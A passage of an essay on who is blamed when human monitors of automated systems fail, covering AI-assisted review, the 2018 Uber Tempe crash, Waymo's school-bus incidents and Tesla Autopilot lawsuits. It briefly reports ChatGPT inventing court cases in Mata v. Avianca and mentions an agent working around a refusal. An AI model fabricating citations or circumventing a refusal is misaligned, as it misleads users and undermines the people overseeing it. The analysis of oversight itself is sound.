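A more favourable account, *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), describes a developer at a large company who did the work of four roles with four agents. Its results are consistent with the idea that one person can do this if the agents take over enough routine work to offset the effort of switching between roles. However, it is a single case, and the arrangement leaves no teammate to notice what the developer overlooked.

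Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work longer without asking for approval, but also interrupted it more often. They were still paying attention, but they had given up the reviewer's main advantage, which is that the agent stops to ask. A person who has to notice trouble without that prompt is a monitor, and has much the same problem as a safety driver.

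### A lawyer who signed without checking

Some reviewers have no such excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger's lawsuit, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague signed and filed the document citing them without reading any of the cases. In June 2023 a federal judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The colleague who signed was in the reviewer's position. He was trained to look up cases in a legal database, and checking these would have taken minutes. He also had a clear warning when the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the decisions. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The judge also objected that the two lawyers had stood by the fake cases after the court questioned them.

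Blaming the reviewer seems fair here because the error was easy to check and he had only one document to read. It would seem less fair if the firm had given him 500 AI-written filings a day to sign.

### Fictional human oversight

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements more like Cigna's, in which an organisation claims that a person supervises an AI system but the person has no practical capacity to exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to do so. A record that someone reviewed the decision is then little evidence that anyone could have stopped it.

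The missing condition differs from job to job. Cigna's doctors lacked time. A developer approving a script lacks evidence unless they open it, and a developer whose agent works around a refusal lacks some authority. The lawyer had everything he needed for real oversight but neglected it. The radiologists are the hardest case for this account. They had the image, the training and the power to disagree, and wrong advice still misled them, so meeting all the conditions makes good review possible but doesn't guarantee it.

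Organisations can't tell whether their oversight is real or fictional by counting approvals. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the system may be very good or the review may be only a formality. They suggest other measures, including the average time spent on each case and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. Both are practical. The 1.2 seconds at Cigna is an example of the first, and Anthropic's dangerous commands are an example of the second. Their article argues a position and doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is.

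An organisation that doesn't measure this may prefer not to know. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that many approaches to AI safety shift responsibility to front-line developers or the tools' users. It also describes organisations that carry out risk management whether or not it reduces risk. A reviewer who catches nothing is still useful to such an organisation as what Elish calls a "liability sponge".

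In one respect, reviewers are easier to blame than people who watch vehicles. A safety driver's attention can drift without the driver realising it, but a doctor who signs a batch of denials without reading the files knows what they are doing. They have made a choice, even if the employer's targets make any other choice difficult. A reviewer in that position can at least tell the employer that the review isn't happening, or refuse to sign, though a doctor can probably do this at less risk than a clerk can.

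## Who was blamed when a monitored vehicle went wrong?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driven by software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and later became the only person criminally charged over the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates crashes like this one to find out why they happened and how to prevent more. It does not assign blame. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the agency's report, is the fullest account of what the car, the driver and the company did.

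### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then used the class and the object's earlier positions to predict where the object would go. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software classed her as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched between the two several times. With 2.6 seconds left it classed her as a bicycle, but it went back to "other" at 1.5 seconds and to a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. With each change, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting either that she was standing still or that she would travel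 along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for a second. Uber had designed this pause, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the driver time to take over, but the driver got no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make the impact less severe. Hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds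 before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Removing the pause would not have been enough to prevent the collision, because Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Deceleration could rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second, to a maximum of 7, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from these limits suggests that braking immediately would have slowed the car by about eight miles an hour, and that it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35. By the time the software recognised the danger, only a person or a different braking system could have prevented the collision.

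### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came from the factory with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber both considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

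Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, re-enacted the crash with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved the incompatibility by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority, and the factory braking then stayed on during tests.

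Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Before then, one person sat at the wheel and a second sat in the passenger seat, recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training as the second person and switched to working alone that October. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

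The second person's job was to record events, so they might not have seen Herzberg in time. But a colleague in the next seat could also have watched the road, and their presence would have made it awkward for the driver to watch a television show. Removing the second person also gave the remaining driver more to do, including using the tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

Uber knew about jaywalkers, the hazard its software could not handle. It trained its safety drivers with motorised dummies that stepped out like jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had in effect left jaywalkers to the drivers, as Bainbridge said designers do with whatever they cannot automate.

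### The driver's phone

Before setting off, Vasquez took a phone out of her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. Records from a streaming service show that her account played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58.

A camera inside the car recorded where she was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the impact. She looked down for the last time six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

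The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that nothing blocked the view and that the site was considerably brighter than it looks in the dashboard video, where Herzberg emerges from darkness only two seconds before the impact and it seems that nobody could have done much. The car was coming out of a bend when the radar first detected her, so even a careful driver might not have noticed her then. She would have been in plain view once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before the impact.

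Vasquez had reacted quickly to an alert earlier in the trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software signalled that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert before the crash itself came far too late for anyone to react.

She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been looking at Uber's tablet. The tablet's records contradict this, since they show that it displayed nothing needing a response and that she did not touch it. Her lawyers later said in court that she had only been listening to the show while reading work messages on her company phone. The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, so the footage doesn't show which phone was there. If her lawyers were right, work distracted her rather than entertainment, but she still wasn't watching the road, and Uber banned using a phone while driving.

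Uber could review the video from the camera inside each car, but it seldom did so unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos. She had no reprimands, and the company gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

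The 18 cases are hard to interpret because Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone and checked so rarely that nobody knows whether phone use was occasional or common. Uber was already recording the evidence that would have answered this. As in the example of 1,000 monitors, a fair judgement of any one driver depends on how common phone use was.

### How the Board ranked the causes

The NTSB distinguishes between a probable cause and factors that contributed. In Tempe, the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Next came three failings at Uber:

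1. inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
2. ineffective oversight of its safety drivers
3. a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency

The Board attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It then listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test cars with a safety driver on board.

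The Board writes its reports to prevent further accidents, not to rank blame, although Vasquez comes first here. Federal law bars people from using the reports as evidence in civil lawsuits over the same accident. Most of this report is about Uber, and the Board made recommendations only to Uber, two government bodies and an association of state motor vehicle officials.

The report also describes Vasquez's behaviour in two ways that seem to conflict. It calls her 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction, yet it describes her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". She started a television show about three minutes before entering a public road, so she didn't drift into inattention that evening, but she may have done so over several months. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and a driver who rarely has to intervene can come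 to believe that it is safe to look away.

The Board had treated earlier crashes similarly. In Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018, drivers were using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. In both cases the Board listed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation in the probable cause. After Williston, it also asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting when drivers stop paying attention.

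Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, among other changes, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The software no longer delayed emergency braking or discarded an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. This was Uber's own simulation, and it used software with six months of further development, so it doesn't prove that the company could have had the same system in March. Adding a second person and a driver-monitoring camera didn't depend on that development.

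### Uber avoids charges and the driver pleads guilty

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the decision on whether to charge Uber to prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County because its own office had worked with the company on a public safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County attorney said she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She returned the driver's case to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). A conviction on that charge would have meant at least a year in prison, according to 3 News Now's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

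Her defence dealt partly with what she had been looking at. Her lawyer also argued that Uber shared the blame, especially because it had put her in the car alone.

On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. Judge David Garbarino accepted the agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The plea spared her the risk of prison, but it also meant no court weighed her conduct against Uber's decisions about the braking, the second person and the unwatched videos.

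Motor Authority, citing the television station Fox 10, reports that prosecutors decided against more serious charges because the Board had found that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash. That finding counts against Vasquez, so it does little to explain why prosecutors would treat her leniently. It makes more sense as a reason for not charging Uber. If that is what prosecutors meant, the Board's finding helped decide who would be blamed, although it was never supposed to assign blame.

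Uber faced some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and the company settled with members of Herzberg's family soon afterwards for an undisclosed sum. It closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid off Vasquez, whom it had already suspended.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The next case involved a remote assistant, who had no steering wheel and whose car was already stationary. At about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other vehicles to stop and wait.

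NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how an empty Waymo robotaxi, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant answered, and a fifth followed the robotaxi. There was no crash.

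The Board's report assigns no cause; it states that the information is preliminary and that the Board is still determining the probable cause. Some headlines nevertheless reported that the Board had found human error, an understandable mistake because the assistant's answer was wrong and the car moved off after receiving it. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) described the assistant's reply without presenting it as the established cause.

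The report leaves out most of what one would need to judge the assistant, including what they could see on the screen, how long they took to answer, and how many other cars they were helping. The flashing lights may have been obvious in the picture, or blurred or out of frame. The wording of the question may also matter, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Senator Markey had worried that agents abroad might not know American roads, but this assistant was in the United States, which makes that explanation less likely.

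Waymo's cars had also been passing school buses in Austin for months, and the company traced many of those violations to its software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

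When NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October, it said earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17, and announced a recall in December. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on November 14.

The correction didn't end the violations. Austin's school district complained in a November 20 letter that five had occurred that month after Waymo's software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the cars may not yet have had the new software, which Waymo was installing until November 17, but that can't explain the violations in January. By the end of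 January, the district had counted 23 violations in total and Atlanta's schools had counted nine, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Austin's district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were using the buses, and Waymo refused.

On November 9, 2026, the regulator opened a new investigation into whether the correction had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the regulator noted that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the correction (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays,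 when school buses hardly run.

The Safety Board's own investigation is expected to take 12 to 14 months, so it may last until early 2027 (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The Board can then recommend changes but can't enforce them (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

This history makes "human error" a poor summary of the problem, even if the assistant was careless. In the violations that led to the recall, the software moved off without sending a question to remote staff. In January it stopped and sent one, which suggests that it still could not reliably detect when a bus's signals were on. To find out how much remote staff contributed overall, investigators would need to count the violations that followed a person's answer.

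Waymo argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. The incident on East Oltorf Street gives this some support, because five other vehicles also passed the bus and the robotaxi was the only one known to have stopped first. But people drive far more vehicles in Austin than Waymo does, so a fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus rather than total violations.

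### Can the software reject bad advice?

Waymo and other companies have answered worries about remote staff by pointing out that the software can reject unsafe advice. But in Austin, a Waymo car accepted a wrong answer from a remote worker and drove past a bus that was picking up children.

The companies' claim may still be true in a narrower sense that the Austin incident doesn't contradict. If an assistant told a car to drive through a spot where its sensors detected a child, the software would have independent evidence of the danger and could refuse. According to Waymo's recall report, the system for detecting and avoiding people kept working while cars drove past the buses.

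But the car requested help because its software was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. This is Bainbridge's objection in reverse, since the computer would have to check a person's answer to a question it could not decide itself. A company can expect software to catch advice that conflicts with what the software detects clearly, but not wrong advice on a question the software could not answer.

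Waymo could reduce the risk by treating the two possible errors differently. A car that waits unnecessarily behind a parked bus loses a minute or two, while a car that wrongly drives past one may hit a child. Waymo could reasonably require a second person to confirm any answer that lets the car go, or make the car wait until the bus moves. This would add to the queue of requests, the kind of problem that led Waymo to drop some confirmation checks after the San Francisco blackout.

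One accepted error can't show how often the safeguard fails. For that, the companies would have to publish how often their staff give wrong advice and how often the software rejects it.

Remote staff also do useful things that get little attention. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The wrong answer in Austin had also come from Novi, eleven days earlier. Land Line reports both events in the same article, but only the wrong answer became a story about remote staff.

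### When the monitor is a customer

Vasquez and the Waymo assistant were paid to watch a machine. Someone who uses Tesla's Autopilot has much the same duty as a safety driver, but has bought the car and chooses when to turn the system on. No employer trains the customer, sets shifts or decides whether a second person should be there. The customer can also turn the system off at any time and drive normally, while a safety driver who did that for long would be failing to do the job. But the customer learns what the car can do mainly from the company that sold it.

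Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot on December 29, 2019, when his Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed both people in the Honda, Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He was apparently the first driver in the United States to face felony charges over a fatal crash involving a widely used partly automated system. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, though relatives of the victims sued both Tesla and Riad.

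Riad's case ended much like Vasquez's, with a plea, probation for the driver and no criminal charge against the company. But his case is simpler, because running a red light at high speed is an ordinary driving offence and he had no employer who had removed a colleague or ignored recordings of his behaviour.

A civil case over a crash in the same year ended differently. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

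Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let customers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla answered that McGee alone was at fault. He was speeding, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. At 62 miles an hour a car covers nearly 28 metres a second, so even a brief search for a phone is dangerous.

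In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee, the driver, responsible for the rest, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, although the jury had held McGee twice as responsible. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs separately.

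A civil trial has an advantage over the criminal cases because the jury can divide fault. It can find that the driver was badly at fault and that the company was too, whereas a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge each party, and a plea ends the inquiry into fault. The percentages are rough judgements, since nobody can measure that Tesla's responsibility was 33 per cent and not 25 or 40, but they are more informative than a verdict that names one culprit.

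In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several groups filed arguments supporting it in July. One of them, the Washington Legal Foundation, contends in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That finding does not by itself rule out punitive damages, because a party with a smaller share of the fault can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The group also claims that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would be a good reason to cancel the award if it is true.

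Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applying that limit to Tesla's share would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Its page on the case lists the appeal as pending.

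### Four cases compared

These cases are famous for reasons that make them unrepresentative. Three involved deaths. The fourth is public because Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. Had the wrong answer been about a parked lorry, it would probably never have come to light. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one, the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Few people have heard of any of these, and nobody has published a count of the crashes that safety drivers prevented.

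The four cases therefore can't show how often monitors fail or are blamed, but they do show that who is penalized depends heavily on the kind of proceeding. Only drivers received criminal sentences, while the largest financial penalty fell on a company that a jury considered less responsible than the driver. The Air France 447 case shows that companies can also be convicted of crimes, at least under French law.

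| Case | What the person could see | Time available | Who controlled the design | Who bore which penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | A lit road with a clear view of the pedestrian, had she looked up | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver, but only 0.2 seconds after the alert | Uber, which also disabled Volvo's emergency braking | Vasquez received three years' supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charge, lost permission to test in Arizona and settled with relatives. |
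| Gardena, 2019 | The road and the red light | The approach to the junction after leaving the freeway | Tesla | Riad received two years' probation. Tesla faced no criminal charge. |
| Key Largo, 2019 | The road ahead, had he not bent down for his phone | The approach to the junction at about 62 miles an hour | Tesla | The jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible, and he settled separately. It held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, which Tesla has appealed. |
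| Austin, 2026 | Whatever the car transmitted, which the preliminary report does not describe | Not reported, but the car was stationary and waiting | Waymo | The Board did not name the assistant or report any penalty. Waymo faces continuing federal investigations. |

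## When is a monitor at fault, and do people judge this fairly?

To judge whether people blame a monitor unfairly, we need a standard for fair blame. Philosophers usually set two conditions, which go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could have affected what happened. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what was happening and what they could do about it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies similar conditions to a person overseeing a delivery drone. This person is morally responsible for a crash only if they contributed to it and understood why the drone was crashing and how to prevent it.

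The words "or should have known" matter a lot for monitors. A driver who never looks at the road doesn't know that a pedestrian is there, but looking is the driver's job, so not knowing is no excuse. The operators at Three Mile Island did look at their instruments, but the readings were misleading.

Control is a matter of degree. Monitors have almost complete control over whether they start watching a film, but much less over whether their minds wander 40 minutes into an uneventful shift.

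People can also be at fault for a lapse they could no longer prevent when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the fault back to an earlier moment when the person met both conditions. A monitor who nods off at 4 am doesn't choose to, but may have chosen to go to a party before the shift instead of sleeping.

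An earlier choice can make someone responsible for a later lapse only if they could roughly foresee where it would lead, and the philosopher Manuel Vargas has argued that people often couldn't. Few applicants know how quickly attention declines, so taking the job is a poor basis for blaming a monitor who later misses something. A lapse can also be traced to the employer's choices. Managers who remove a second crew member can take weeks to decide, so they usually have more control than the monitor has in the last few seconds, and often more knowledge.

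Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who set an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles her email under rules she wrote. The argument applies better to a company that designs a monitoring job than to the monitor, who didn't write the rules. A monitor may still owe investigators an explanation, but that doesn't mean the monitor deserves punishment.

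### Error, risky habit and recklessness

Many hospitals and airlines use a practical version of these ideas called just culture. The aim is for staff to report their mistakes without fear, while the employer still disciplines serious misconduct. A version popularised by the American safety consultant David Marx distinguishes three kinds of behaviour:

- An error is something the person didn't mean to do, such as pressing the wrong button. The employer should support the person and look for a cause in the equipment or procedures.
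- A risky habit is a choice whose danger the person doesn't recognise or wrongly thinks is justified, often because a shortcut has always worked. The employer should coach the person and remove whatever makes the shortcut attractive.
- Recklessness is a decision to ignore a serious risk that the person knows about and can't justify. Here discipline is appropriate.

The response depends on the monitor's behaviour, not the harm, so a monitor who watches videos at work should get the same response whether or not the machine fails during a video.

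The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, which he credited to Neil Johnston. The test is whether a competent peer with the same training and information would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, because a replacement would probably make the same mistake. The events at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island came close to a natural version of this test, because two different crews made the same mistake.

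Asking what a typical peer would have done is less useful if everyone has picked up the same bad habit. If every driver on a shift texts, a typical peer would have texted too, but a competent one would not have. The habit is still unacceptable when everyone shares it, but how widespread it is counts as evidence against the managers who allowed it.

A competent monitor who misses one failure in ten seems at fault for each miss, because most peers would have caught that failure. It would be fairer to compare how often the monitor and their peers miss failures over many shifts.

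The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who decides which category a case belongs in matters more than where the lines between categories are drawn. An employer who has ignored an employee's habit for months has an obvious reason to call it reckless after an accident.

### The case for blaming monitors

Monitors accept a duty that other people's safety depends on. A pedestrian has no say in whether a company tests its software on her street, and the safety driver may be the only protection she has. A driver who can't stay attentive can ask for a break or pull over. One who carries on without watching is being paid for protection they aren't providing. Armies punish sentries who fall asleep on duty, even though everyone knows that sentries get tired, because other soldiers rely on them to stay awake.

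Monitors also choose some of their lapses. The research on declining attention covers people who were trying to watch, so it is a weak excuse for someone who had stopped trying. In the 1993 flight simulation, people whose only task was to watch did it well.

Monitors' lapses are also not much more excusable because their company could have predicted them. Insurers can predict roughly how many people will drive drunk next year, but we still blame people who do. Similarly, even if a company can predict that a tenth of its monitors will watch videos at work, it still isn't acceptable for any of them to do so.

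Excusing lapses might lead to more of them. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is direct evidence that accountability can make people more careful, at least in a laboratory. But the participants expected to explain themselves, not to face prison, so the study doesn't show that prosecuting someone after a fatal crash makes other monitors more attentive.

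Another argument for holding monitors responsible is that it shows them respect. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that holding people responsible is part of treating them as adults, and that someone who never does so treats them as things to manage. A company does this when it thinks of its monitors only as parts with a known failure rate. A good monitor might reasonably be insulted to hear that nobody could have expected better.

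### The case for blaming whoever designed the job

Whether a monitor is at fault for a lapse of attention depends on whether they could have avoided it, not on whether somebody predicted it. Drunk driving is a poor comparison for most lapses, because almost anyone can avoid driving drunk with reasonable effort, while even motivated people who watch for rare signals miss some of them. Signing a contract that requires eight hours of perfect attention doesn't put a monitor at fault for failing to meet it, because nobody can.

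The employer is also the only party that can change the rate of misses by much. In the earlier example, 1,000 monitors miss 100 dangerous failures a year between them. A monitor who halves their own inattention prevents one miss every 20 years, while an employer that halves everyone's inattention, for example by scheduling breaks, prevents 50 a year. The employer can measure the rate, and it keeps the money it saves by leaving the job as it is. If it chooses to accept 100 misses a year, it seems wrong to treat each one as a separate surprise and blame a different employee each time.

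This argument applies only to lapses that conscientious people would also have. If some monitors watch videos on shift and nobody checks, both the company and those monitors are at fault.

Punishment may also weaken care, because it gives people a reason to hide their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's database of aviation incidents, unless it involved an accident or a crime. The industry then learns about errors that would otherwise stay secret. A company could similarly punish monitors only for recklessness, while still expecting them to explain their performance, which seems to help.

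### Applying the standard in Tempe

Vasquez was at fault by this standard. She chose to start a television show and to look away for about a third of the drive, and the research on attention doesn't excuse those choices. She was also at fault under tracing, because although she couldn't see Herzberg while looking at the console, she could have foreseen that the phone would draw her eyes from the road.

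It is harder to say whether this was a risky habit or recklessness. Months of uneventful driving can make a person stop noticing a risk, but Uber had trained her with dummies, so she had good reason to know what she was there to catch. Looking down for up to 26.5 seconds at a time on a public road, after that training, seems closer to recklessness than glancing at a message would.

Nobody can properly apply the substitution test, because Uber rarely checked its recordings of other drivers. If half of them used their phones, this would show that Uber managed them badly, but not that a competent driver would have watched television.

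Uber was also at fault. It had more time to think than the driver did, and it chose to remove the second crew member and run the car without Volvo's emergency braking. Either an attentive driver or Volvo's system would probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

Finding Uber more at fault doesn't make Vasquez less at fault. If a hospital requires two nurses to check a dangerous drug and neither reads the label, each has failed completely at their own task. Blame has no fixed total, although a court may have to divide compensation into percentages that add up to 100. Only Vasquez received a criminal sentence, so the unfairness in Tempe is easier to see in the penalties than in the finding that she did wrong.

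### Applying the standard in Austin

The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus had control in a narrow sense, because a "Yes" would presumably have kept the car waiting. Whether they met the knowledge condition depends on what was on their screen. School Bus Fleet reported clear weather, but the assistant could see only what the car transmitted. Unless they answered without looking, this seems to have been an error rather than a risky habit or recklessness.

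Waymo could easily apply the substitution test by showing the same images and question to 100 other trained assistants, mixed in with ordinary requests and at the usual pace. If 30 of them also answered "No", the company should change the question or the picture.

If only one assistant made the mistake, it was unusual, but that assistant might still not deserve blame. A careful assistant who answers 100 requests a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong will make a mistake every ten working days on average, and one of those mistakes may involve a school bus. An error rate much higher than their colleagues' would count against the assistant, as would a record of answering requests faster than anyone could review them.

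Waymo's share of the fault is easier to show. By January it had known for months that its cars were passing stopped school buses, yet one wrong answer from the assistant was still enough to send a car past one. An ordinary slip by the assistant would not excuse Waymo for designing the system that way.

### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

Researchers study how people assign blame by asking them to judge invented accidents. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who watched and could override the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver headed towards a pedestrian and the second driver failed to steer away, so both made a mistake. In others, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered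 into the pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on separate 100-point scales.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver far more than the other, by about 64 points in the first study. It hardly mattered whether the driver at fault was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the person more, mainly because they blamed a machine less if it shared the car with a person. For the same behavior in the first study, machines averaged 68 points of blame in a car with two machine drivers. A machine that drove while a person watched got 57.2, and a machine that watched while a person drove got 53.4.

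This is good evidence that putting a human in the loop draws blame away from the machine, but weaker evidence that people are being unfair. A company that sells a car with no human driver implies that the car can cope alone, whereas a car with a human monitor comes with a warning that it can't, so people might reasonably judge the monitored car's failure less harshly.

The size of the difference also varied a great deal between the five studies.

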